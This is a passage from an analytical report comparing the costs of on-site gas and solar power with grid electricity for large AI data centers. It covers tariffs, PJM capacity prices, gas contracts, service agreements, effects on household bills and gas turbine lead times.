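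The grid price in this comparison may be too low over long periods. RaboResearch raises gas and maintenance costs by 2.5 percent a year but gives the grid price only for 2025. If that price rose at the same rate, it would average about $103 over 15 years, and the combined-cycle plant would still be cheaper than the grid even if it were financed at 10 percent interest.

### From a bare plant to a complete site

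The lowest published costs are for a single plant with no backup. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) models a 627 MW data center in West Texas, sized to match one standard combined-cycle unit. Power costs $61 per MWh over 20 years, in 2028 dollars. This includes a return on capital. If the plant runs at full output all year, its total cost of $2.9 billion and its cost per MWh are consistent with a discount rate of just under 10 percent.

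But the data center in this example loses power whenever the plant stops. S&P Global gives common estimates of 2 percent of the year for breakdowns and 7 percent for scheduled maintenance, which together come to 788 hours, or almost 33 days. A second identical plant would cover most of that time. It would add about $30 per MWh in capital costs, raising the total to about $91. If the data center's average demand is 85 percent of its peak, the total rises to about $102.

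Lazard's range for combined-cycle plants, $51 to $129 per MWh, is also for plants without dedicated backup. Most of the spread comes from differences in running hours. The $51 plant costs $1,450 per kilowatt to build and runs at 90 percent of capacity, while the $129 plant costs $2,100 per kilowatt and runs at 30 percent. At 90 percent, the more expensive plant's power would cost about $61 per MWh. Lazard's $90 midpoint shouldn't be used for a data center because it reflects a plant that varies its output with grid demand.

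Those capital costs are out of date for new orders. Lazard reports quotes of $2,400 to $2,600 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants that would start up after 2028. The consultancy E3 (2026) expects a median of about $2,500 for those starting in 2030, and about $1,700 for heavy-duty turbines without steam recovery. E3's July update, *RECOST Q3 2026* (2026), reports no sign that gas plant costs will fall this decade. Under Lazard's other assumptions, a plant that costs $2,500 per kilowatt and runs at 90 percent of capacity would produce power for about $67 per MWh, still excluding the cost of a spare.

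BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) gives a global benchmark of $102 per MWh for new combined-cycle plants, up 16 percent in a year and the highest on record. It also reports that turbine costs in the United States have doubled in two years and that combined-cycle costs there are far above the global average. The $102 benchmark is hard to reconcile with S&P Global's $61, since both are for similar technology. Fewer running hours would explain some of the gap, as they do in Lazard's range. The global benchmark also mixes countries with very different fuel and financing costs, so it is weak evidence about any particular American site.

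*Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) is the only one of these models that prices both the generating plant alone and the complete site. It compares nine on-site technologies with a grid whose price rises as data centers add demand. Power from a combined-cycle plant costs $47 per MWh at the plant's terminals, but about $114 for a complete site, compared with $92 for grid power. The complete-site figure includes standby charges, which a utility collects for keeping capacity ready for a customer that normally generates its own power.

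Standby charges and batteries can explain some of the $67 difference, but probably less than half. A standby charge of $10 per kilowatt per month would add about $16 per MWh, like the demand charge in the earlier example, and the battery in the earlier worked example would add up to $11. Together these make $27, so the other $40 must come from higher standby charges or from other parts of the site, such as spare generators. The result still matters because grid power is cheaper even though Curcio lets data center demand push up its price, which should favor self-supply.

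SemiAnalysis also attributes the premium mainly to reliability. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that on-site gas power is in most cases "structurally much more expensive" than grid power because a single plant has to match the uptime of a whole network. Six months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called the comparison "much more balanced" because AI companies had started to accept more downtime, not because the equipment had become cheaper. Many of Meta's own AI data centers now aim for only 99 percent uptime and have no backup generators.

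Backup can also add to the cost of grid supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that backup generators cost about $1 million per megawatt. At a 10 percent return and an 85 percent load factor, that adds $22 per MWh over ten years or $16 over 20, before fuel. For a grid-supplied data center that buys these generators, an $86 grid price becomes $102 to $108. Comparing an on-site plant that includes spare capacity with the utility rate alone therefore overstates the on-site premium by $16 to $22 per MWh. If neither site needs backup, this correction doesn't apply, but the on-site plant also avoids much of the cost of overbuilding.

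### Small plants cost more

Newkirk and colleagues designed gas plants for data centers of many sizes and picked the cheapest design for each. Before any adjustment for construction speed, size affects cost much more in their results than in the other models, most of which cover a single large plant. For a site in eastern Colorado, with gas at $7.70 per million Btu, a plant of 10 to 20 MW costs $250 to $300 per MWh. Costs fall by about $150 per MWh from the smallest sites to the largest, at 320 MW, where the cheapest combined-cycle designs approach grid prices.

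On-site power costs more at small sites partly because of economies of scale in construction. Under the scaling rule that Newkirk and colleagues use, a 20 MW plant costs about 2.5 times as much per kilowatt as a 320 MW plant of the same type. Turbines also come in fixed sizes, so a small site may have to buy capacity it can't use. Only large plants can justify the steam equipment that combined-cycle designs need. Where gas is expensive, these designs become the cheapest choice at about 180 MW, and smaller sites have to use turbines that burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour.

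The high gas price accounts for another part. Lowering it from $7.70 to $4 would cut the cost of power from a small turbine plant by about $43 per MWh. Newkirk and colleagues use each state's average industrial price and note that sites near pipeline hubs may pay less.

The main reason for caution about the $250 to $300 figure is that the model has no reciprocating engines. The smallest of its 16 gas turbines are aeroderivatives, which are poorly suited to a 10 MW site, while engines come in much smaller units. With gas at $7.70 and capital repaid over ten years at 10 percent, power costs about $152 per MWh at a 20 MW site that needs four 5 MW engines and installs seven, as in the earlier table of fleet sizes. That assumes the small site pays the same price per kilowatt as a large one, which is optimistic. Still, a small site probably has a cheaper option than the turbine plants in the model.

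Other choices in this model change its gas costs by smaller amounts. Newkirk and colleagues use a 7 percent discount rate over 27 years, which lowers the capital charge compared with ten years at 10 percent. The diesel backup for their gas plants raises that charge. All prices are in 2022 dollars, so four years of inflation at 2.5 percent would add about 10 percent to every figure.

### Solar with batteries

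For solar power with batteries, the published costs run from about $57 to more than $600 per MWh. The models are pricing different services.

BloombergNEF's $57 is the global average for combined solar and storage projects that developers added in 2025. These projects typically move some midday power into the evening and rely on the grid for the rest. Lazard's U.S. range of $61 to $156 is for a solar farm with a four-hour battery that has half the farm's power rating, so this design also relies on the grid. RaboResearch's solar figures, $49 at year 15 and $34 at year 30, cover only the panels and appear to leave out interest.

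S&P Global prices a solar and battery system that runs a data center through an average day. The same 627 MW site would need 2,705 MW of solar panels and a 903 MW battery that lasts ten hours. The system costs $130 per MWh before tax credits, more than twice as much as the gas plant without backup. S&P Global acknowledges that it would fall short during several days of weak sun or when snow covers the panels.

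Newkirk and colleagues require their systems to supply the full load in at least 99 percent of hours in a typical year. For a site in the Permian Basin of West Texas with a design load of 131 MW, power from a system with conventional alternating current costs $330 per MWh. Power from a system that runs entirely on direct current costs $270, because it needs no inverters and loses less energy in conversion. The cost varies widely by location, and it depends more on the depth of the worst five-day cloudy spell than on average sunshine. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $210 per MWh at the Colorado site and $610 at the California site.

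BloombergNEF argues that solar with four-hour batteries can meet a substantial share of data center demand at a lower cost than gas. That may be true of a site with grid or gas backup, but it doesn't show that an off-grid site can do without gas. Curcio finds that four-hour storage can supply at most about 18 percent of a site's annual energy, which is close to the 17 percent of hours that one four-hour discharge a day covers. For continuous supply without gas or grid backup, the relevant estimates are $130 and $270 to $330, and the gas plants in most of these models are cheaper at large sites.

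In Newkirk and colleagues' Colorado example, solar is cheaper than gas turbines for sites below about 30 MW. Using engines instead of turbines would probably lower that threshold. Construction speed can also reverse the ranking, depending on the value of the computing done before the slower option would be ready.

### The choice of grid price

Some of the disagreement about the premium comes from the assumed price of grid power. *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* (2026), by the analytics firm Modo Energy, pairs a high engine cost with a low grid price. It uses illustrative figures of $125 per MWh for engines and $66 for the grid, a premium of $59. With RaboResearch's grid price of $86, the premium would be $39.

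In the clearest example, *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) finds on-site gas cheaper than the grid in Texas. It models a data center whose computing equipment draws 94.7 MW on average. Grid supply costs $75.9 million a year, and an on-site combined-cycle plant costs $55.6 million, or 26.7 percent less. That is about $91 per megawatt-hour of computing load for the grid and $67 for the plant.

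The calculation uses Texas prices from 2023, when delivered gas averaged $2.63 per million Btu and wholesale electricity was expensive. With gas at $4, the plant would cost roughly $10 per MWh more but would still be cheaper than the grid. But at the industrial rate of $55 per MWh that Newkirk and colleagues use for Houston, the on-site plant would cost more than the grid even at 2023 gas prices. Neither electricity price is clearly the right benchmark for a new gigawatt-scale customer. The wholesale price comes from a single year, and the industrial rate is an average that leaves out new substations and lines, so Newkirk and colleagues describe their grid costs as a lower bound.

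Newkirk and colleagues use a grid rate of $185 per MWh for southeastern California, more than three times the Houston rate. Gas is also expensive in California, which makes on-site gas power less attractive there. Fuel prices alone make power from their gas plants $80 to $110 per MWh more expensive in California than in Oklahoma. Gas-fired power stations set the wholesale electricity price in most American markets, so cheap gas and cheap grid power usually occur in the same places. A low on-site cost from one region therefore shouldn't be compared with a grid price from another.

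### Where the disagreements come from

The table changes one assumption at a time, mostly within a single model, to show how much each one matters.

| Assumption | Values in use | Effect on cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 5 to 30 years | RaboResearch's combined-cycle plant costs $101 over 5 years and about $50 over 30 |
| Discount rate | Apparently none in RaboResearch, 7% in Newkirk and colleagues, about 10% in S&P Global | The same plant over 15 years costs $55, $70 or $78 |
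| Overbuild | None in S&P Global, 40 to 65% in Rabobank | S&P Global's plant costs $61 alone and $91 with a second unit |
| Running hours | 30 to 90% of capacity in Lazard | Lazard's more expensive combined-cycle plant costs $129 or $61 |
| Gas price | $2.63 to $7.70 per million Btu | $32 for a combined-cycle plant and $43 for engines |
| Plant size | Up to 320 MW in Newkirk and colleagues | About $150 between the smallest and largest sites |
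| Grid price | $55 in Houston, $86 to $95 in national comparisons | No effect on the plant, but up to $40 on the premium |

For an American site of 200 MW or more, with gas near $4, the usable estimates run from about $80 to $125 per MWh. The low end is for a combined-cycle plant that runs for 15 years with little spare capacity, and the high end is for an engine plant that its owner pays off in five years. Curcio's $114, Modo Energy's $125 and S&P Global's estimate for a plant with a second unit all fall within this range. Estimates of $47 to $67 cover only the plant itself or leave out interest, and estimates of $250 to $300 apply only to small turbine plants with expensive gas.

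Engines and aeroderivative turbines, which developers can get sooner than combined-cycle plants, cost about $95 to $125 per MWh. That is between zero and about $40 more than grid power at national prices of $86 to $95, and roughly $30 to $70 more where grid power costs $55 to $66, as in Houston or Modo Energy's example. A combined-cycle plant kept for 15 years could cost about $15 per MWh less than grid power at the national prices, if the site can tolerate the plant's outages or has another source of backup.

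## What tariffs and contracts show about the price of grid power, gas and on-site supply

The grid prices in the published models range from $55 to $185 per MWh. American industrial customers paid an average of $96.40 per MWh in August 2026, up 7.3 percent in a year, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Summer prices tend to be higher than the yearly average. If the 2025 average of $86 also rises by 7.3 percent, the 2026 average will be about $92, within Rabobank's range of $90 to $95.

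### Industrial rates by region

Industrial electricity prices vary widely by region. The national average was $81 in 2024, according to EIA's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector*.

| Region | Industrial price in 2024, $/MWh | Some states in the region |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 163 | Massachusetts 182 |
| Pacific coast | 154 | California 215, Washington 66 |
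| Middle Atlantic | 85 | Pennsylvania 79 |
| East North Central | 81 | Illinois 88, Ohio 71 |
| South Atlantic | 78 | Virginia 90, Georgia 72 |
| West North Central | 77 | Iowa 68 |
| Mountain | 77 | Wyoming 80, New Mexico 54 |
| East South Central | 67 | Mississippi 68, Tennessee 62 |
| West South Central | 61 | Texas 61, Louisiana 56 |

New Mexico had the cheapest industrial power in the country, and Texas was not far behind. Developers plan some of the largest on-site gas plants in these two states, where the premium over grid power is highest. Engine power at $95 to $125 per MWh costs about $40 to $70 more than New Mexico's 2024 industrial rate, so price alone can't explain these projects.

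EIA calculates these prices by dividing utilities' revenue by their sales, and they may not match what a data center pays. Utilities can classify large customers as either commercial or industrial. Nationally, commercial power cost $46 per MWh more than industrial power in 2024, but in Virginia it cost $3 less. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its commercial price is probably lower because many of them are in that class and pull the average down.

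### Capacity prices in PJM

The 2024 figures also predate a steep rise in the cost of capacity in PJM. PJM buys capacity in auctions for delivery years that start in June, and electricity suppliers pay for it according to their customers' demand at peak times. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25. The price rose to $269.92 for 2025/26, $329.17 for 2026/27 and $333.44 for 2027/28, and is $325.00 for 2028/29. The last three prices are at a cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators.

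These prices are for a megawatt of accredited capacity, which is the output PJM expects from a plant when the grid is under most strain. PJM wants 1.2 MW of installed capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, but it credits an average installed megawatt with only about 0.78 MW. Each megawatt of peak demand therefore requires 0.94 MW of accredited capacity. The cost per megawatt-hour is

Capacity cost = P × F / (24 × L)

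P is the auction price, F is the 0.9401 MW of accredited capacity per megawatt of demand, and L is the load factor. For a constant load, the 2028/29 price is 325 × 0.9401 / 24, or $12.73 per MWh. At an 85 percent load factor, it is about $15. The 2024/25 price came to a little over $1.

A 1,000 MW data center would pay about $112 million a year for capacity at the new price, up from roughly $11 million at the old one. If suppliers pass on the whole increase, the industrial price rises from $71 to about $82 per MWh in Ohio and from $79 to about $90 in Pennsylvania. Customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price (PJM, 2026).

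PJM's simulation of the auction without the cap gives an even higher price of $554.72, or about $22 per MWh for a constant load. In northern Illinois, the simulated price is $776.69, or about $30 per MWh. The cap applies to four auctions, and PJM has scheduled the fourth for December 2026.

Even at the capped price, the latest auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard. PJM planned a separate purchase of backstop supplies but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power auction*). Data centers that connect to PJM's grid may therefore face a charge that current prices don't include.

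### Minimum payments and standby charges

Utilities increasingly require large customers to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered AEP Ohio to bill new data centers above 25 MW for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for up to 12 years. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for Dominion, with 14-year contracts that bill customers for at least 85 percent of contracted demand for transmission and distribution and 60 percent for generation. In Texas, a 2025 law directs the regulator to make large customers contribute to the cost of connecting them, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers* explains.

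These minimums make little difference to a data center that uses its full connection. But if a data center contracts for 1,000 MW at $10 per kilowatt per month and never draws more than 500 MW, the utility bills it for 850 MW, and the demand charge comes to $27 per MWh instead of $16.

A minimum payment also makes a full-sized grid connection expensive as backup for an on-site plant. On the same terms, a site that generates all its own power would still owe the utility $102 million a year, or about $14 for each megawatt-hour the site uses.

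Some utilities offer customers in this position a standby service, typically for a monthly fee per kilowatt reserved plus a charge for any energy used. At $10 per kilowatt per month, reserving the whole load adds the same $16 per MWh as a demand charge. Reserving only a quarter adds about $4, but the site must then cut its computing if the whole plant fails. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, has a connection category for sites that limit their withdrawals in this way.

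A data center that shares a power plant with the grid may also have to give up power at times. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Holbrook and colleagues report that under such arrangements, ERCOT can order the data center to switch to backup or reduce its demand. The plant must then return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. A data center that can't tolerate these interruptions has to buy backup generators, which add $16 to $22 per MWh before fuel, by the earlier estimate.

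### How a gas contract is built

Most American gas contracts start from the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that this price will average $3.37 per million Btu in 2026 and $2.88 in 2027. The contracts then add or subtract a regional difference, which depends on local supply and pipeline capacity to other markets. In West Texas, where oil wells produce gas as a by-product, prices have at times fallen below zero because the pipelines were full.

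The buyer must also get the gas to the site. A firm transport contract specifies a maximum daily quantity, the points where gas enters and leaves the pipeline, and sometimes a minimum pressure. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut it off when capacity is short, often in the coldest weather. A large campus usually needs its own branch line. Trailblazer Infrastructure, which is developing a campus in Sweetwater, Texas, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension.

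The next table adds up these costs for a 1,000 MW engine plant in 2027. It assumes no regional price difference and an illustrative transport fee of $0.50 per million Btu of reserved daily capacity. It also assumes that the site uses 85 percent of its reserved capacity and pays off a $120 million branch line over ten years at 10 percent.

| Part of the price | $ per million Btu | $ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
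| Gas at Henry Hub | 2.88 | 24.50 |
| Firm transport | 0.59 | 5.00 |
| Branch line | 0.31 | 2.60 |
| Total | 3.78 | 32.10 |

The total is close to the $4 used in the worked examples, which excluded pipeline charges. A smaller site would pay more per MWh for the same branch line, $26 at 100 MW, so a small site has to be close to an existing pipeline or get its gas by truck. Sites that want protection against a pipeline failure also have to pay for a second feed, stored liquefied gas or generators that can burn another fuel.

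Gas transport contracts can outlast a site's need for bridge power because pipeline companies want long commitments before they build. If the site in the table moves to grid power after five years but has reserved pipeline capacity for ten, it owes about $37 million a year for capacity it no longer needs, unless it can resell that capacity. A take-or-pay clause in the gas supply contract has a similar effect, because the buyer must pay for a minimum volume even if it burns less.

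Buyers can reduce the risk of gas price changes by hedging. In a fixed-price swap, for example, the buyer and a bank agree on a price of $3.50. If the market price averages $5.00, the bank pays the buyer $1.50, and if it averages $2.50, the buyer pays the bank $1.00. Either way, the buyer's gas costs $3.50 before transport. Without a hedge, a 1,000 MW engine plant spends about $63 million more per year for each $1 increase in the gas price. In January 2026, EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) forecast a 2027 price of just under $4.60, about $1.70 above the November forecast. That increase would add more than $100 million to the plant's annual gas bill.

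### How much gas a gigawatt needs

A plant that supplies 1,000 MW around the clock produces 24,000 MWh a day. If its engines burn 8.5 million Btu of gas per MWh, it needs 204,000 million Btu a day. A cubic foot of American pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant would use about 197 million cubic feet a day.

A contract for the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas supports this estimate. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which Holbrook and colleagues say is enough for about 750 MW of engines, or 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt. The campus's air permit application covers 5,230 MW, about seven times what the contracted gas could supply. Gas contracts are therefore a better guide than permit applications to what a developer will build.

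Developers plan to install 2,450 MW of Bloom fuel cells at Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The site's planned pipeline, which missed its August 2026 start date, would carry about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. At a heat rate of 6 to 7 million Btu per MWh, the fuel cells would need 340 to 397 million cubic feet a day at full output, so the pipeline is just large enough. It could supply only about 1,900 MW of aeroderivative turbines, which burn more gas for the same power.

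### Gas prices outside the United States

American gas costs a small fraction of what buyers in Europe and East Asia pay. Since the conflict between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, tanker strikes and other disruptions have limited shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz. EIA reports that futures prices in October averaged $28.51 per million Btu in Europe and $28.59 in East Asia. The next table applies these prices to the base-case engine and combined-cycle plants from the earlier comparison, excluding the cost of local delivery.

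| Gas benchmark | $ per million Btu | Engine plant, $/MWh | Combined-cycle plant, $/MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2027 forecast | 2.88 | 95 | 98 |
| Europe, February 2026 | 11.27 | 166 | 151 |
| Europe, October 2026 | 28.51 | 313 | 262 |
| East Asia, October 2026 | 28.59 | 313 | 262 |

Even at the February price, on-site gas power would have cost about $70 per MWh more in Europe than in the United States. Efficiency also matters far more in Europe. Power from engines costs slightly less than power from a combined-cycle plant at American gas prices, but $51 per MWh more at Europe's October price.

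Expensive gas also raises grid prices, so the premium over grid power would rise by less than these totals suggest. But grids with a lot of nuclear, coal, hydro or wind power depend less on gas than an on-site gas plant does. The American results are more likely to apply in countries that produce their own gas and sell it at home for well below the export price.

### Buying on-site power as a service

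A data center owner can sign an energy-as-a-service contract, under which a specialist company owns and operates the power plant and sells the owner the electricity. VoltaGrid, Williams and Solaris sell power this way, as do some manufacturers, including Bloom Energy and Enchanted Rock. Some providers also truck in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready.

Oilfield service companies have joined the market because they already own suitable equipment. Halliburton, for example, has formed a partnership with VoltaGrid. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies says these companies can now charge more for the same machines and get longer contracts (quoted in Good, 2026).

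Providers seldom publish a price per megawatt-hour, but the engine plant in the earlier worked example can be used to estimate roughly what they must charge. Its capital and maintenance costs come to about $525 a year per kilowatt of peak load. To cover these costs and earn a 10 percent return, a provider with a ten-year contract would have to charge about $44 per kilowatt per month, plus gas. The monthly charge would be about $66 with a five-year contract and about $37 with a 15-year contract, not counting any rebuild. Raising the return to 15 percent on the ten-year contract would add about $13 per MWh.

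Contract length therefore strongly affects the price, and long terms are common. Nebius, a cloud computing company, has agreed to buy power from 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells for ten years. Bloom will probably have to replace the fuel cell stacks at least once in that time. A contract for power, unlike a purchase of fuel cells, can leave that cost with the manufacturer.

A customer who leaves early normally has to cover the provider's unrecovered investment. For a 1,000 MW engine plant on a ten-year contract, about $1.6 billion of the original $2.6 billion would still be unrecovered after five years. The provider might recover much of this by moving the engines to another site, so a customer with enough bargaining power could negotiate a lower termination fee. But lenders want a long contract with a creditworthy customer before they finance the plant.

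These contracts also guarantee capacity and uptime. An investor interviewed by Troutman Pepper Locke says data center operators look for 99.999 percent uptime, which allows about five minutes of outages a year, while a single gas or coal plant reaches around 90 percent. A provider has to close that gap with spare units, batteries or a grid connection and includes their cost in the price, so a customer who accepts 99 percent should pay less.

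A contract's remedy for missed uptime matters as much as the uptime percentage it guarantees. At $104 per MWh, an hour of power for a 1,000 MW site costs about $88,000. A refund of that amount would cover only a small part of the cost of leaving billions of dollars of computing equipment idle.

Holbrook and colleagues report that contracts for on-site power usually have stronger penalties for late delivery and poor uptime than agreements with utilities. Price comparisons leave out this advantage over grid power. But the customer may sign separate contracts for the data center and its power, as at some of the sites Oracle is developing for OpenAI. The customer can then owe rent on a building it can't use if the power plant is late, or capacity fees for power it doesn't need if the building is late.

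Grid customers are starting to sign similar long-term contracts. In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with companies that would build new power plants or storage for them, under agreements that often last ten years or more. A data center that buys power this way pays for new equipment at today's prices, as it would with an on-site plant, and also pays to use the grid.

### The effect on other customers' bills

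Rissman and Gimon (2026), in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, argue that on-site gas plants could raise household bills more than connecting the same data centers to the grid would. Data centers compete with other customers for gas, which pushes up its price. Gas plants supply about 40 percent of American electricity and set the power price in most hours, so electricity becomes more expensive too. A regulator can make a grid-connected data center pay rates that cover the costs it causes, but has no such power over a private gas contract. On-site plants also tend to burn more gas per megawatt-hour, because developers can't get efficient combined-cycle turbines quickly.

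Rissman and Gimon cite a BloombergNEF count of 100 GW of planned on-site gas capacity. If developers built all of it, with 30 percent overbuild and a load factor of 85 percent, the plants would burn about 13 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is 11 percent of American production in 2026, and somewhat less than the country exports as liquefied natural gas. This demand could raise prices. But Holbrook and colleagues expect only about 3 GW of computing capacity to be running on behind-the-meter power by the end of 2026, and those sites use less than 1 percent of the country's gas.

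The best reply is that these data centers would also use a lot of gas if they were on the grid. Rissman and Gimon describe two campuses as relying on on-site power, but Entergy will supply one of them, Meta's Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana, over the grid from new gas plants. If efficient combined-cycle plants on the grid replaced the full 100 GW of on-site capacity, they would still burn nearly 10 billion cubic feet of gas a day, so generating the power on site would add only about 3 billion. The difference would be larger if the grid met some of the new demand with solar, wind or nuclear power.

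Connecting data centers to the grid also raises costs for other customers, and regulators have not always prevented this. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). NRDC's *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM* estimates that PJM customers will pay another $163 billion through 2033, with very little of it going to new power plants. An off-grid data center does not add to the demand that sets PJM's capacity price. In Wisconsin, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Who Really Pays for Data Centers Powered By Fossil Fuels?* reports that a utility will recover the cost of two gas plants, priced at $1.2 billion and $280 million, through customers' bills.

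The capacity charges that the monitor attributes to data centers average almost $8 billion a year. A $1 increase in the gas price would cost American gas users about $35 billion a year, so an increase of about 22 cents would cost them as much as those charges. The comparison is rough because it uses one region's capacity costs and the whole country's gas bill, and higher gas prices would also raise electricity bills. Some of the capacity cost may also be avoidable. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) attribute $12 billion of it between 2025 and 2027 to errors in PJM's model.

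It's too early to tell how well gas supply will keep up with demand. EIA cut its 2027 price forecast even though it expects exports to grow, partly because production is rising faster than demand. But mild weather also contributed, and most of the planned on-site plants are not yet burning gas. For now, data centers on PJM's grid probably cost other customers more than off-grid ones do. That could change if developers build most of the 100 GW, or if regulators make grid-connected data centers pay the full cost of new capacity.

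Rissman and Gimon want states to require data centers to bring their own clean power, which would avoid the effect on gas prices. They say wind and solar with batteries can compete with gas on cost. That can be true for sites with a grid connection, but off-grid solar costs much more in the published models.

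## How long on-site plants take: orders, delivery and permits

A grid connection typically takes three to seven years, and paying more for on-site power brings little benefit if the plant takes as long. Fuel cells, engines and small turbines usually arrive sooner, but a large turbine ordered today may take longer than the grid connection.

### From order to first power

A developer can order generators, apply for an air permit and arrange a gas line at the same time. The slowest of these sets the date when installation can finish, so the time to first power is roughly

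T = max(factory wait, air permit, gas line) + installation

The table combines order-to-operation times from Rabobank with factory and installation times from Pandey and colleagues. It does not include the time needed for permits and gas lines.

| Generator | Factory wait | Installation | Order to first power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid oxide fuel cells | About two months at best | A few weeks | From about 90 days |
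| High-speed engines | 12 to 18 months | A few weeks | 12 to 24 months |
| Medium-speed engines | 12 to 18 months | Up to 10 months | 15 to 28 months |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 12 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks | 12 to 36 months |
| Industrial turbines | 12 to 36 months | A few weeks | 12 to 36 months |
| Heavy-duty turbines and combined-cycle plants | 5 to 6 years for the newest GE Vernova slots | About 2 years | 3 to 7 years, or 7 to 8 for the newest slots |

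The 90-day figure for fuel cells comes from Oracle, a Bloom customer, and can't apply to a very large order. Bloom says it can be producing 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, the 2,450 MW planned for Project Jupiter would use Bloom's entire output for almost 15 months, although the first units could start running much earlier.

The wait times for engines and small turbines date from December 2025 and May 2026. They may have grown since, because developers ordered about 20 GW of on-site generation in the second quarter of 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. For aeroderivative turbines, Rabobank gives one to two years, while Pandey and colleagues give up to three years for the larger models.

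GE Vernova gives longer lead times for heavy-duty turbines than Rabobank does. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company was taking reservations for 2031. By October, it was selling slots for 2032. If a turbine arrives in 2032 and the plant around it takes two more years to build, it will start producing power in about 2034.

The gas pipeline can also take longer than the generators. In Louisiana, a 13-mile pipeline for new utility plants is due to open 19 months after its federal application, even though it needs no compressors. If a developer's engines arrived in 15 months and its permit in 12, a pipeline like this would still delay the plant by four months. Pipelines that stay within Texas need approval from a state commission, and need federal permits only for water crossings.

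Transformers and medium-voltage switchgear can also delay a plant, because data centers buy the same equipment for their own electrical systems. Labor can cause delays too. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Engine plants don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, so they compete for workers with the data centers next to them.

### The turbine shortage

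GE Vernova reported that its gas turbine backlog grew from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. It reached 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 (Levin, *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*, 2026), 116 GW in the second and 122 GW in the third. These totals include slot reservations, deposits that hold a place on the production line. Customers converted 10 GW of reservations into orders in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

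GE Vernova shipped 5 GW in the third quarter, and at that pace its backlog would take about six years to clear. The company signed 11 GW of new orders and reservations in the same quarter, down from 20 GW in the second. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, reported that the chief executive acknowledged the slowdown to investors. But new orders and reservations were still more than twice shipments, so the backlog kept growing.

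The other two large manufacturers also have long backlogs, with 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW of large turbines at Mitsubishi (Jaffe, 2026). Siemens Energy builds about 20 GW a year, so its backlog is about three and a half years of output. That suggests some buyers could get a turbine sooner from Siemens Energy than from GE Vernova, although Holbrook and colleagues put the first open turbine slots past 2030.

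Data centers are only part of the demand for gas turbines. GE Vernova has about 100 gas customers in 25 countries, and about 80 percent of them are utilities and other traditional buyers, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). A fall in AI spending would therefore shorten the queue but not eliminate it.

Blades and vanes for the hottest section of the turbine are the tightest part of the supply chain. Manufacturers cast them from nickel alloys, often as single crystals, with small amounts of scarce metals such as rhenium and yttrium, and China restricts yttrium exports. The turbine cores also need high-temperature ceramics, which are in short supply. Four companies make most of the blades and vanes in the West: Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also make parts for civilian and military jet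 engines, so power plants compete with aircraft for their output.

These companies have reason to be careful about expanding. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, at the height of an earlier boom, and then orders collapsed. Its annual output fell below 10 GW at its lowest point between 2017 and 2022. The blade makers are much smaller than the turbine companies they supply, so a new casting plant would be a heavy loss for them if demand fell again.

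Engine makers can expand production more easily than gas turbine makers because engines run much cooler, at roughly 600 to 700°C, and consist mostly of ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminum.

| Manufacturer | Main products for data centers | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Turbines of all sizes | 24 GW a year by 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | Turbines of all sizes | From about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028 to 2030 |
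| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Turbines of all sizes | 30 percent more output |
| Caterpillar | Engines and industrial turbines | Nearly three times its 2024 output of large engines, and 2.5 times its 2024 turbine output by 2030 |
| INNIO | Engines | From 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030 |
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells | 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 |

GE Vernova is adding capacity at its factories in France and South Carolina, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. Pandey and colleagues note that producing 24 GW a year would only return the company to its 2007 to 2016 output. Even at that rate, the current backlog would take five years to clear.

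### What the shortage has done to prices

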